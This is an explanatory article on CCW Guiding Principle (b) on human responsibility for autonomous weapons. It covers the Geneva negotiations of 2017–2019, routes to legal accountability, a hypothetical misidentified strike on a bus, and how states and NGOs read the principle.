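# CCW Guiding Principle (b): human responsibility for decisions on the use of autonomous weapons

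## What does principle (b) say, and how did states agree on it?

Guiding principle (b) is one of eleven statements on autonomous weapons that governments endorsed in Geneva in November 2019. They did so as parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The principle's core idea is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. It is two sentences long, creates no legal obligation, and leaves open much of what diplomats have argued about since.

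### The treaty and its working group

The CCW is a framework to which states can attach protocols as new weapons appear. Its five protocols so far cover non-detectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war (United Nations, 2018). In 2026, 128 states were members, known as High Contracting Parties. They decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a mandate or a decision (VCDNP, 2018). The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can pass a resolution by majority.

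States began discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2014. A year earlier Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial executions, had raised concerns about accountability for weapons that pick their own targets, and key delegations in Geneva wanted to treat the issue as a matter of arms control and the law of armed conflict rather than human rights. Three years of informal meetings followed. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) recounts that the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in December 2016. The group is open to every High Contracting Party, and other states, international organisations and NGOs can attend. It also adopts its reports by consensus.

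Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage one or more targets by itself once a person switches it on. The states that wrote principle (b) had not agreed on a definition. Some delegations thought one was essential, while others thought the talks could continue without it. Principle (b) does not depend on a definition, because it covers "weapons systems" of every kind.

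### The wording

Principle (b) reads: "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained since ..." The GGE first adopted this wording in paragraph 21 of the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) and kept it unchanged in 2019.

Principle (b) uses the term "human responsibility" rather than "human control", which many delegations would have preferred. A requirement of control would concern what a person can do to a weapon, such as aim, supervise or stop it. Responsibility concerns a person's relation to a decision, so someone can be responsible without operating the weapon. The principle also doesn't specify which human is responsible. It could be the operator, the commander, the engineer or the minister who approved the purchase.

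The phrase "decisions on the use of weapons systems" is ambiguous for autonomous weapons. Deciding to use a rifle is nearly the same as deciding to shoot a particular person, but someone can decide to use an autonomous weapon without choosing the specific target. In 2018 the GGE heard about an anti-tank artillery weapon that had been in service for fifteen years. Its crew chooses only the target area. The warhead carries two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan an area 200 metres across. If the sensors find a target, the warhead activates; otherwise it destroys itself. Nobody can call the munitions back after release. The officer who orders the fire has clearly made a decision on the use of a weapons system and must answer for it, but no human has decided to hit that particular vehicle. Principle (b) does not specify whether the officer's order is enough. Elsewhere in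 the same report the GGE wrote of "decisions on the use of force", which arguably covers the individual strike, but the report does not explain the difference.

"Must be retained" is strong language for this list, in which several other principles use only "should". The word "retained" also implies that the drafters believed humans hold this responsibility today and could lose it. But the principle doesn't specify who must retain it, whereas a treaty article would normally oblige each party to do something.

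Under principle (b), human responsibility "must be retained" since accountability "cannot be transferred" to machines. The first clause is a demand, which a government can fail to meet, while the second states a fact about machines or a premise of law, which nobody can violate. Dominique Lambert, a philosopher of science at the University of Namur, told the GGE in April 2018 that a machine cannot be held accountable or penalised for its actions. An officer who blames the software after an unlawful strike is trying to escape accountability but has not transferred it to the software.

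The fact that machines cannot answer for a decision implies that humans must stay responsible only if somebody has to answer for it. The GGE supplied this step in a neighbouring principle, now (d), under which states must ensure accountability, among other means through a chain of human command. The argument also needs a step that appears nowhere in the list, namely that a person can properly answer only for a decision over which that person had real responsibility. Without it, a state could name an officer to take the blame for whatever a weapon does, however little the officer could foresee or influence, and this would provide accountability on paper but defeat the purpose of principle (b). Agreeing that machines cannot be held accountable has therefore not taken states very far. Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, start from that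 agreement and ask how anyone would ensure accountability in practice.

Principle (b) is hard to interpret partly because its drafters used "responsibility" and "accountability" without defining either. On a natural reading, responsibility means making a decision and having the duty to make it lawfully, while accountability means having to answer for the decision and bear its legal or disciplinary consequences. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records that delegations at the April session asked a panel of experts how the two differ and which mattered more for the talks. The summary that the Chair attached to the final report that autumn omits the question, and the principles contain no answer to it.

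The sentence on the life cycle came from a diagram, the "sunrise slide", which the Chair of the GGE had shown delegations to set out the points at which people shape what a weapon does. In its final form the list ran from political direction before development, through research, testing and certification, deployment and training, to use, the option to abort, and assessment afterwards. The GGE added that accountability "threads together" these points. Considering the whole life cycle can widen the principle to cover the people who write the targeting software or certify it years before any battle. It can also weaken the principle, because a government may argue that careful design and testing already supply much of the human involvement, leaving less to do at the moment of attack. Some delegations anticipated this concern and argued that spreading control over many stages does not dilute responsibility.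 The drafters still used a weaker verb for the life cycle, which states "should" consider, than for human responsibility, which "must" remain.

### From state responsibility to human responsibility, 2017 and 2018

The GGE held its first meeting from 13 to 17 November 2017, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* lists among the group's conclusions that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapons system in armed conflict. International law has traditionally held states responsible for what their armed forces do. The conclusion does not address which person, if any, made the decision. It also does not seem to have been the most contested point. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an NGO coalition that seeks a ban on autonomous weapons, reported in its *Report on Activities* (2018) that the most heavily negotiated part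 of the 2017 report concerned the topics for the following year.

Gill, in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*, later described the guiding principles as a negotiated outcome based on the 2017 consensus that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to LAWS. Gill's own label for principle (b), "non-delegation of human responsibility", suggests a ban on delegation, but the agreed wording treats the transfer of accountability as impossible and calls only for responsibility to stay where it is.

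In April 2018 delegations disagreed about whether the group should affirm human control over a weapon's critical functions, the selection and engagement of targets. Many wanted it to, but others saw difficulties with the term. Gill recalls that "meaningful human control" attracted some because it seemed to offer compliance with IHL without new rules, that others distrusted it for the same reason, and that people understood it in different ways. The Chair listed eight nouns that could follow "human": participation, involvement, responsibility, supervision, validation, control, judgment and decision. Principle (b) uses "responsibility". The reports give no reason for the choice, but the governments' positions suggest that the word probably suited a body that works by consensus, because those that insisted on "control" and those that rejected it could both accept "responsibility".

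The second session of 2018, from 27 to 31 August, was harder. Surber (2018), in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues*, counted 26 delegations that demanded a legally binding instrument, among them Austria, Brazil, Pakistan and, for "fully" autonomous weapons only, China. France, Germany and Switzerland favoured a political declaration. Australia, Israel, South Korea and the United States opposed taking either step immediately and wanted to keep talking, partly because, they argued, nobody yet understood what human control meant. The session ran eight hours over and ended at 1:10 in the morning on Saturday 1 September. The group kept its existing mandate to discuss, without agreeing on a treaty or a declaration, but it agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", with the sentence on human responsibility as item (b). Two days later the United Nations published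 the statement *Secretary-General welcomes consensus on possible guiding principles* (2018).

Neither the 2018 report nor the Chair's summaries name the delegation that proposed the sentence. Two earlier statements resemble it. A French and German proposal for a political declaration in 2017 would have affirmed that humans should be responsible for final decisions on the use of force and for maintaining control over autonomous weapons, and Lambert's remark of April 2018 is similar to the clause about machines. Other possible sources include a paper on general principles from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, and a paper on areas of convergence that Brazil submitted in August 2018. Resemblance is weak evidence of authorship, so it remains unclear who proposed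 the sentence. The wording of the conclusions changed several times in the last days. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version for each day from 29 August to 1 September.

Another paragraph of the 2018 report shows more clearly what was in dispute. In it, the GGE repeated that humans must retain responsibility for the use of force. It added that this responsibility "could extend" to intervening in a weapon's operation when compliance with IHL required it, but only as far as "possible or feasible". States could agree that a human remains responsible, but not that a human must be able to stop the weapon.

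### The eleventh principle, 2019

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the GGE in 2019, when it met from 25 to 29 March and on 20 and 21 August. By then, several governments had started to build on the 2018 list. Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg counted principle (b) among those of "prime importance" for framing the discussion, according to *Convergence*, a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX (Kayser and Beck, 2019). Austria told the March session that legal obligations, responsibility and accountability "can by definition not be outsourced to machines".

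The group made two changes to the list. It dropped the word "possible", and it added a principle on human-machine interaction as the new item (c), moving the principle on accountability and the chain of command from (c) to (d). Under the new item, the interaction between people and weapons "should ensure" that the use of weapons based on these technologies complies with international law. This interaction "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities, among other things. Of the eleven principles, this one comes closest to describing what humans have to do to keep the responsibility that principle (b) assigns to them, but it doesn't specify how much interaction is needed.

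The wording is vague because states disagreed over the term "human control". The final sitting lasted until 3:08 a.m. on 22 August. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, wrote that the United States objected to every reference to human control, with France, Russia and the United Kingdom its most vocal supporters, and that these delegations particularly wanted the term kept out of the new principle. Acheson campaigns for a ban, but researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describe the outcome in much the same way. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, report that the US delegation insisted on removing the stand-alone phrase "human control", which the GGE had used in earlier reports. The United States preferred "human judgement", and both it and Australia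 argued that "control" was open to different and even contradictory readings. Principle (b), which uses neither term, was kept unchanged.

The fullest account of how far states agreed is the summary of the year's talks by the Chair, Gjorgjinski, published as an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). The summary is his own, and states did not negotiate its text. It records that delegations reaffirmed their "strong conviction" that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force, and that humans can exercise this responsibility at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. Many, though not all, also held that only humans can comply with IHL and that humans must make the judgements needed to authorise force.

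Delegations disagreed on the details. Some called for direct human control in both the design and the use of a weapon, but delegations differed on whether anyone needed to supervise it in real time, and some pointed out that many existing weapons do not allow this. Several thought control depended on being able to intervene after activation, while others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which no one can intervene. Another view was that a human judgement loses its validity if it is made too long before the attack, which would count against a system that someone launches and leaves to search for hours. Delegations still could not agree on what "human control" meant or whether the term was useful.

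States also disagreed about whether autonomy could create an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person can be held legally answerable. Belgium held in March that a commander always remains responsible for the consequences of using a weapons system, so no gap should ever arise. Brazil feared that LAWS would dilute the concept of accountability. If Belgium is right, keeping a human responsible, as principle (b) requires, mostly means applying existing rules, but if Brazil is right, a commander might be responsible in name while the law offers no way to hold that commander to account.

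### Legal status

The GGE annexed the eleven principles to its 2019 report (CCW/GGE.1/2019/3) and recommended that the High Contracting Parties endorse them. The parties endorsed them at their annual meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019, and the meeting's final report (CCW/MSP/2019/9) lists them in Annex III. The United Nations (2019) catalogue dates that report 13 December, which is probably why some accounts wrongly place the meeting in December.

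Endorsement did not make the principles law. The introductory lines affirm them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government that accepted principle (b) in 2019 remained free to oppose a treaty article based on it or to press for a stricter one. A binding rule would have required a new protocol or some other treaty. Gill draws a general distinction between treaties, which states can implement through domestic law, and political commitments, which depend on dialogue, reciprocity and the damage to a state's reputation if it breaks them. States' existing obligations still apply. A commander who orders an unlawful attack with an autonomous weapon violates IHL regardless of principle (b).

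The principle has broad support. China, France, India, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all took part in the 2018 session, and any one of them could have blocked it. This also helps explain why the principle contains so little that a reluctant government would need to reject.

France and Germany soon presented the principles as a political declaration, titled "11 Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", through the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal grouping of states they had launched. Article 36 (2019), a British disarmament organisation, noted that this reframing allowed the two governments to argue that they had fulfilled earlier assertions. They had sought a political declaration in 2018 without success, and some delegations had regarded one as an interim step towards a treaty. The GGE, however, had treated the principles as a basis for further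 work and might still develop and elaborate them. The new title did not change the wording or legal force of principle (b).

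## How does the chain of command in principle (d) support principle (b)?

Principle (b) rules out holding machines accountable but does not explain how to hold people accountable. Principle (d) partly fills that gap. It requires accountability for "developing, deploying and using any emerging weapons system in the framework of ..." to be ensured "in accordance with applicable international law". The only means it lists is "the operation of such systems within a responsible chain of human command and control". An inquiry into who is accountable for a strike would therefore examine the people who ordered, planned and carried it out, and the law that already binds them.

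*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes what the law requires people to do before and during an attack from how they are held accountable afterwards. It finds that the GGE had debated the required conduct at length but had paid much less attention to accountability.

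Under principle (d), accountability has to cover development as well as use, but the chain of command covers only the "operation" of a weapon. An engineer at a defence contractor may therefore have to answer for the weapon despite usually being outside the chain. The principle also doesn't define "responsible". As Bo and colleagues point out, states agree that such a chain must exist but have not described what it would look like for an autonomous weapon.

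### The routes to accountability

State responsibility is the broadest route. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001 in non-binding articles that lawyers widely regard as customary law. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is simple for soldiers because article 91 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation where the case demands it. A private developer's conduct counts as the state's only if the developer acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own.

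These general rules do not require a guilty mind, but a specific obligation may. Lawyers disagree about whether the most important obligation, Additional Protocol I's ban on making civilians "the object of attack", covers only deliberate attacks. The United States holds that harm from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate IHL, while Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful harm even when a malfunction causes it. States also have duties long before any attack, such as training their forces and, if they have joined the Protocol, reviewing the legality of new weapons. Bo and colleagues note that other states rarely complain of a breach of these duties alone, because a skipped review does not by itself injure anyone and a state need not publish what its reviewers found.

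The main treaty on individual criminal responsibility is the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC) and gives it jurisdiction only over human beings. Under article 25, a person can be liable for committing a crime, alone or with others, for ordering or inducing it, or for assisting it in order to make it easier. Article 30, in Public.Law's edition of the *Rome Statute*, requires intent and knowledge by default. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who programs a weapon to attack a market meets this test, and so does one who is virtually certain that the weapon will hit the market.

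Recklessness is the harder case. It means seeing a serious risk and taking it without justification, and many scholars think article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes it. For comparable war crimes, Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which the ICRC and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read as including recklessness. But under the Protocol, an attack is a war crime only if it kills or injures civilians, which the Rome Statute does not require. Ordinary negligence is not enough under either treaty.

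Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to commanders who knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and who did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to stop them or refer the matter for prosecution. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than intent. Under article 86 of Additional Protocol I (ICRC, 1977), a subordinate's breach does not free superiors from "penal or disciplinary responsibility" if they knew of it or had information that should have alerted them. Article 87 requires states to make their commanders prevent such breaches and act against offenders.

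On the usual reading of the law, command responsibility applies only when a human somewhere below the commander has committed a crime, so it fits principle (d) less well than it first appears to. Some writers have compared an autonomous weapon to a soldier under command, which would make the commander liable for whatever it did. The comparison fails on that reading, because a crime requires a mental state and a munition has none. It also conflicts with principle (b), and with principle (i), under which states should not anthropomorphise these technologies when they make policy.

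Military disciplinary rules cover some carelessness that war crimes law does not. Each state writes its own rules, so the required mental element varies, but negligence is often enough. The US manual for courts-martial defines simple negligence as a lack of the care that a reasonably careful person would have shown in similar circumstances. An officer who ignored a weapon's manual might face a disciplinary penalty without having committed a war crime. Administrative inquiries can begin without any suspicion of a crime. Bo and colleagues expect them to matter more as weapons become more autonomous, because breaches may increasingly result from many connected failures rather than one person's decision to break the law.

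### A hypothetical strike

Suppose a commander authorises an autonomous munition to attack air-defence vehicles anywhere in a 10 km by 10 km area for four hours. An operator loads the target profile and launches the munition, which nobody can recall after launch. In the third hour it destroys a civilian bus and kills the passengers, because its sensors matched the bus to the profile of a missile launcher. Lawyers had approved the weapon for this kind of mission, recent intelligence showed little civilian traffic, and nobody involved expected the munition to hit a bus.

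The operator almost certainly committed no war crime, because they followed an apparently lawful order and neither meant to attack civilians nor knew that the munition would. This would be less clear if the operator had watched the munition approach the bus on a live video feed and not aborted the attack. IHL requires forces to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. It is unsettled whether failing to do so is itself a war crime, partly because the negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

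The commander also lacked the intent and knowledge that article 30 requires. Article 28 does not apply either, since the only subordinate involved committed no crime. The commander still had a duty to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. An inquiry might ask whether the intelligence could stay reliable for four hours, or whether anyone had checked the 100 square kilometres for bus routes. If the commander was careless, disciplinary action could follow, but neither treaty makes a failure to take precautions a war crime by itself.

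The most plausible charge against the developer would be assisting a war crime, but here there is no war crime to assist. Even if there were, the ICC would require proof that the developer acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and few people who write targeting software have that purpose. Timing could also be an obstacle, because war crimes must have a connection to an armed conflict, and the developer may have finished the software years before this one began.

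The state can deny that the strike was unlawful, though not that it was the state's own act. Under IHL, proportionality depends on the harm that the attacker expected beforehand, so the deaths alone do not prove a violation. The victims' government would have to show that the precautions were inadequate, or persuade a tribunal that a mistaken attack on civilians breaches the principle of distinction. If everyone took proper care, the strike may have been a lawful accident. There would then be no accountability gap in the strict sense, because such a gap requires unlawful harm. The state might still offer the families an *ex gratia* payment, which is compensation without an admission of liability.

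If the commander in the same case had read test results showing that the munition misidentified one in five large civilian vehicles as launchers, and launched it anyway, this would look like recklessness. Bo and colleagues think that a user who knowingly ran such a risk might be guilty of a war crime under Additional Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute. With little traffic, knowing the error rate would fall well short of knowing that civilians *will* die. On a road that dozens of buses use every afternoon, it would come close to certainty and might also meet the ICC's standard.

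The commander's knowledge affects others too. Because the commander is a human subordinate who may have committed a crime, a superior who knew or should have known of the plan and let it go ahead could now be liable under command responsibility. The state would find it much harder to argue that its forces took all feasible precautions. The developer, who reported the error rate honestly, is in a better position than before.

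Suppose instead that the same test results existed, but procurement officials withheld them from the commander. The commander would then be in roughly the original position. Users of a weapon may assume that its testers acted in good faith, as Bo and colleagues argue, since no one in a large organisation can check everything. But a commander who had heard of earlier misfires and asked no questions would have a weaker excuse.

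Accountability shifts mainly to the officials who hid the results. Their conduct counts as the state's, and if they also kept the results from the lawyers who reviewed the weapon, the state may have breached its duty to review it properly. Convicting the officials of a war crime would be difficult. Article 25 covers crimes committed through another person, even an innocent one, but article 30 still requires intent and knowledge, and the officials may only have wanted to protect a budget. If a private company had hidden the results on its own initiative, the state would be responsible only for its own failure to test and review the weapon.

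The munition behaves the same way in all three versions. The legal outcome depends on who knew about its faults. A chain of command may not establish who knew, because testers and engineers outside it have much of the relevant knowledge.

### Would an accountability gap remain?

Some campaigners think the original version of the case, in which nobody foresaw the strike, shows what is wrong with autonomous weapons. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, considers the possible defendants and finds that most would escape liability. The weapon cannot stand trial, and punishment could not deter it. The people who deployed it would be directly liable only if they intended to commit a crime.

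They are little more optimistic about command responsibility. There would be no guilty subordinate, and a commander might not understand the technology well enough to anticipate a particular unlawful act, or might be unable to prevent it because communications had failed or the weapon acted too quickly. Addressing the CCW in April 2016, Human Rights Watch accepted that someone who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a war crime could presumably be held responsible, but it considered an unexpected unlawful act more likely and more troublesome.

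The two organisations also examined civil lawsuits, using the United States as a test case because its courts are relatively open to litigation. They found that the US military is immune from lawsuits over its policy choices, wartime combat activities and acts in foreign countries. Contractors are immune from claims about acts in wartime, and from claims about designs that follow government specifications unless they deliberately misled the military. A no-fault scheme could compensate victims without a trial, but Human Rights Watch and the clinic rejected this as a substitute for accountability because it would not punish or deter anyone. They concluded that states should ban fully autonomous weapons.

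In a 2019 paper for the organisation Article 36, *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"*, Richard Moyes gives a different account of where such gaps come from. He reads principle (d) as a general assertion that accountability depends on the human structures around a weapon. On that reading, if a strike goes wrong and nobody answers for it, the fault lies in how people organised command, not in the technology as such. Moyes also criticises people, including some opponents of these weapons, for describing a machine as unable to obey the rule on proportionality. That rule binds people, who can always decide not to launch.

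This is a good answer to the parts of *Mind the Gap* that treat the weapon almost as a soldier, capable of "criminal acts" of its own. If the munition is only a weapon, the commander is the one who attacked the bus. But Human Rights Watch and the clinic anticipated this reply and argued that treating the weapon as a tool changes little, because its operator would still be unlikely to have foreseen the deaths. They are right about the original bus case, since reorganising the chain of command cannot create a criminal intent that nobody had. Better organisation could still give the commander the test results, shorten the mission or keep the weapon away from roads. Any of these would make the deaths less likely and make it harder to plead ignorance.

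Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as accountability. Human Rights Watch wants personal accountability, in which a court condemns and punishes a guilty individual. Principle (d) refers only to "applicable international law", which includes reparations by states and disciplinary measures. If those are enough, the gap is much smaller.

Bo and colleagues' findings support both sides. They drew on legal research, interviews and an expert workshop in February 2022, so their study is good evidence of where the law is unsettled but does not show how often real cases would fail. Much of their evidence on criminal law supports Human Rights Watch's position. Intent and knowledge require foresight, so a court cannot convict anyone for unforeseeable weapon behaviour. Opaque software can make it hard to prove what caused a death. Even negligence may be hard to prove, because people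 tend to trust automated systems and may not notice the risks.

Other findings fit Moyes's view better. The disputes over recklessness, omissions and precautions are older than autonomous weapons, and states could settle them. State responsibility can cover failures that are spread across many people, and a weapon's digital logs might make some strikes easier to investigate. Bo and colleagues recommend that states work out who must do what, when and where, within and beyond the chain of command. They also argue that a weapon whose design prevents investigators from tracing violations to people would probably be incompatible with IHL, and that states should not deploy it. That qualifies Moyes's claim a little, because the flaw in such a weapon would be technical, although someone would still have chosen to deploy it.

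Moyes does not think that the chain of command solves the problem either. The commentary for Article 36 warns that a commander could be accountable under the institution's rules but "not reasonably responsible" for the outcome, because the institution had given the weapon too much scope to act. If the area in the bus case grew to 100 km by 100 km and the mission to four weeks, the commander would still have signed the order and could still face an inquiry. But the commander could know very little about what would be driving through that area in the third week, so punishment would provide only formal accountability.

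Moyes expects this to happen gradually, as armed forces adopt the technology and become used to a looser connection between responsibility and accountability. Both might spread across so many people that neither rests with anyone. Moyes saw signs of this in British and Australian papers to the CCW, which relied on a broad system of bureaucratic procedures. Bo and colleagues describe a related legal dispute among experts over whether a single person, such as the commander, must be responsible for all the judgements that IHL requires in an attack, or whether people throughout the chain can share them. The four-week order would be very hard to justify if the commander had to make every judgement alone, but easier if the work of programmers, testers and planners counted too. The phrase "responsible chain" is loose enough to allow either reading.

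## How do states and NGOs interpret the principle?

Governments that endorsed the wording of principle (b) still disagree about what it requires. The United States, the United Kingdom and several allies treat it as a restatement of law that well-run armed forces already follow. Austria, Brazil and many others argue that people can be responsible for an attack only if they have enough control over it, and that this calls for new rules. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners consider the principles too weak to count as policy. These positions overlap, and China and India combine parts of them.

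### The commentaries of 2020

Much of the evidence about national views comes from papers written in 2020. When the pandemic forced the GGE to cancel its June meeting, the Chair, Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked governments to comment in writing on the eleven principles and explain how they apply them at home. Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* gives the deadline as 1 August.

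Counts of the replies differ. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, lists 30 papers: 28 from individual states, one from nine states together and one from the Non-Aligned Movement. *'Autonomous' weapons* (Minor, 2020), an analysis for Article 36, also counts 30 papers from states. Laura Bruun's account of the year's talks for SIPRI counts only 23, perhaps because some arrived late. Six of the nine states behind the joint paper sent nothing of their own, so 34 of the CCW's 125 parties at the time, not including India, put their names to a commentary or working paper.

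Kārkliņš found six points of agreement in the replies. States agreed that IHL governs the use of LAWS, that the guiding principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle, and that the CCW was still the right place for the talks. They also agreed that they needed national measures to ensure lawful use, and that their legal reviews had to account for the technology's unusual features. Finally, they wanted more work on the type and extent of human involvement or control that the law requires.

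The point about the life cycle applies the second sentence of principle (b) to the whole list. None of the six points addresses who should be held accountable for an unlawful strike, and Bruun counts the prevention of an accountability gap among the year's most divisive subjects. In September's discussion of that gap, Brazil, Germany and the United States, among others, suggested considering the accountability of designers and developers. Germany and the United States also recommended rigorous testing and training.

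Finland and France thought states could already apply the principles at home, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted more work on them first. Delegates from 56 parties discussed the papers at a meeting in September. Russia had sent a commentary but stayed away, and later insisted that the meeting had "no official status".

### Existing law and military practice

In its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the US government set out in detail how principle (b) reflects existing law. It wanted the GGE to develop the principle by explaining how established rules on state and individual responsibility apply to weapons with autonomous functions. Under these rules, a state is responsible for every wrongful act of its armed forces, whatever weapon they use. A designer, developer, procurement official, commander or operator is responsible for "his or her decisions governed by IHL".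 Their legal duties may depend on their role and authority, and their decisions must not be judged by information that came to light later.

The US delegation said in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) that machines are not "intervening moral agents". If one person hands another a gun, the second person's free choice to fire it may change who is to blame. A weapon makes no such choice, so its behaviour cannot relieve its user of responsibility.

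For principle (d), the United States listed practices that help ensure accountability, most of which would apply equally to artillery or aircraft. Forces should operate under a clear chain of command and a system of military law, report and investigate possible violations, and punish offenders where appropriate. They should also test each weapon rigorously, train commanders to understand its likely effects, and write procedures against which they can later judge an operator's conduct.

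The US commentary also bears on the ambiguous phrase "decisions on the use of weapons systems". The United States asked the GGE to accept that forces may lawfully use a weapon that selects and engages targets even when its operator had no specific target in mind. One example is an active protection system, which detects and shoots down incoming projectiles. The crew decides to switch the system on but makes no decision about individual projectiles. This implies that deciding to activate a weapon can be enough for human responsibility. The commander would still have to consider how reliably the weapon identifies targets and which civilians might be nearby while it operates.

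In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* for that year's GGE sessions (the UN's version is dated 8 August). The paper repeats the first sentence of principle (b) and adds that humans must remain accountable "at all times" for decisions on the use of force. It lists twelve good practices for the interaction between people and weapons, including legal review, testing in realistic conditions, controls that operators can easily understand, and a domestic legal framework for holding personnel accountable. The parties would "intend to" implement the practices "as appropriate", which falls well short of a legal duty.

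The United Kingdom made a similar case to the GGE in 2023. In its *UK Intervention* on responsibility and accountability, it agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to a machine" and described how it builds accountability into a weapon's whole life. This starts with the concept and continues through development, legal assessment, acceptance into service and the decision to deploy. After that, accountability rests with trained operators, commanders at every level and their specialist advisers, under written orders and procedures. The UK concluded that it "already operates a robust framework" for ensuring its forces can use new weapons lawfully, and offered its measures as good practice for others.

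This is also a reply to states that want a rule about control at the moment of attack. In the British view, people shape much of what a weapon will do before anyone fires it. A commander who knows from realistic tests how a munition behaves near civilian traffic may have more influence over the result than a supervisor who has two seconds to press an abort button.

But the United Kingdom was describing its own procedures, and outsiders can do little to check whether such procedures work. According to Bruun, Chile and Switzerland complained in 2020 that national processes lacked transparency. A written framework can also look complete even if it has never been tested by a case in which someone had to be held responsible for civilians killed by an autonomous weapon.

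Russia's interpretation of principle (b) is less clear. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) names Russia and the United States as leading opponents of a new treaty, but a government can oppose a treaty without sharing the American interpretation of the principle.

### Control as a condition of responsibility

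Brazil argued for human control in two papers of August 2020, which FUNAG, a foundation attached to its foreign ministry, reprinted in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Brazil wrote that after activating an autonomous weapon, an operator may not be sure what it will hit, or when or where. The programmer doesn't have full control either, because the machine works out its own actions from the goals and rules the programmer set. Brazil argued that artificial intelligence therefore widens the "cognitive distance" between the decision to activate a weapon and the consequences of the attack. People would still be responsible for these events, but would have less and less influence over them.

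Brazil did not think that human judgement, the term the United States prefers, could solve this problem. It associated judgement with military doctrine and commanders' discernment, and control with the operation of the weapon. A commander can judge carefully and in good faith, and the weapon may still do something the commander never intended. Brazil therefore wanted people to keep the ability to supervise an attack, intervene in it and stop it. It also suggested that a weapon should require a supervisor's password before switching from semi-automatic to fully autonomous mode, which would at least help to establish who had authorised the change.

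Brazil proposed a new CCW protocol with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, but it did not demand a human decision about every shot. It accepted more autonomy in defence against missiles, where people have too little time to react, and wanted tighter control in offensive operations, especially in populated areas.

Austria (2025) started from almost the same premise as the British government but reached the opposite conclusion. It told informal consultations that accountability "cannot be transferred from humans to machines or algorithms", and warned of a high risk that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. It saw limits on, for example, the geographical scope of an operation as a way to link human intent with the outcome of an attack. Because governments understood "control" and "predictability" so differently, Austria thought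 it necessary to specify how forces should achieve control.

Other states and organisations also link human control to accountability. Human Rights Watch recorded that Colombia and Ireland described human control in September 2020 as a means of ensuring accountability. The coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE in March 2026 that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control.

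The coalition had said in its 2020 commentary that, for such control, operators should understand the environment and the weapon, including what the weapon might identify as a target, and have enough time to deliberate. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, give its operator relevant information, and allow someone to intervene after activation. Limits on its targets, area of operation and mission length would strengthen control. The coalition did not think any one of these measures was enough.

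The ICRC's position also centres on human control. In its statement *Autonomous weapons*, published on 18 November 2026, it urged governments to act without delay to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. An earlier ICRC and SIPRI study, which Brazil drew on, divides control into three kinds: restrictions on the weapon itself, such as limits on its types of target; controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area; and supervision by a person who can override the weapon.

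Many states support the term "human control", though exactly how many is uncertain. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Commonalities, CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, "at least three-quarters" of states had focused on it in 2020. The organisation's later report found that at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke in September (about two-thirds) had used the term. At least 16 of them referred to "meaningful" human control.

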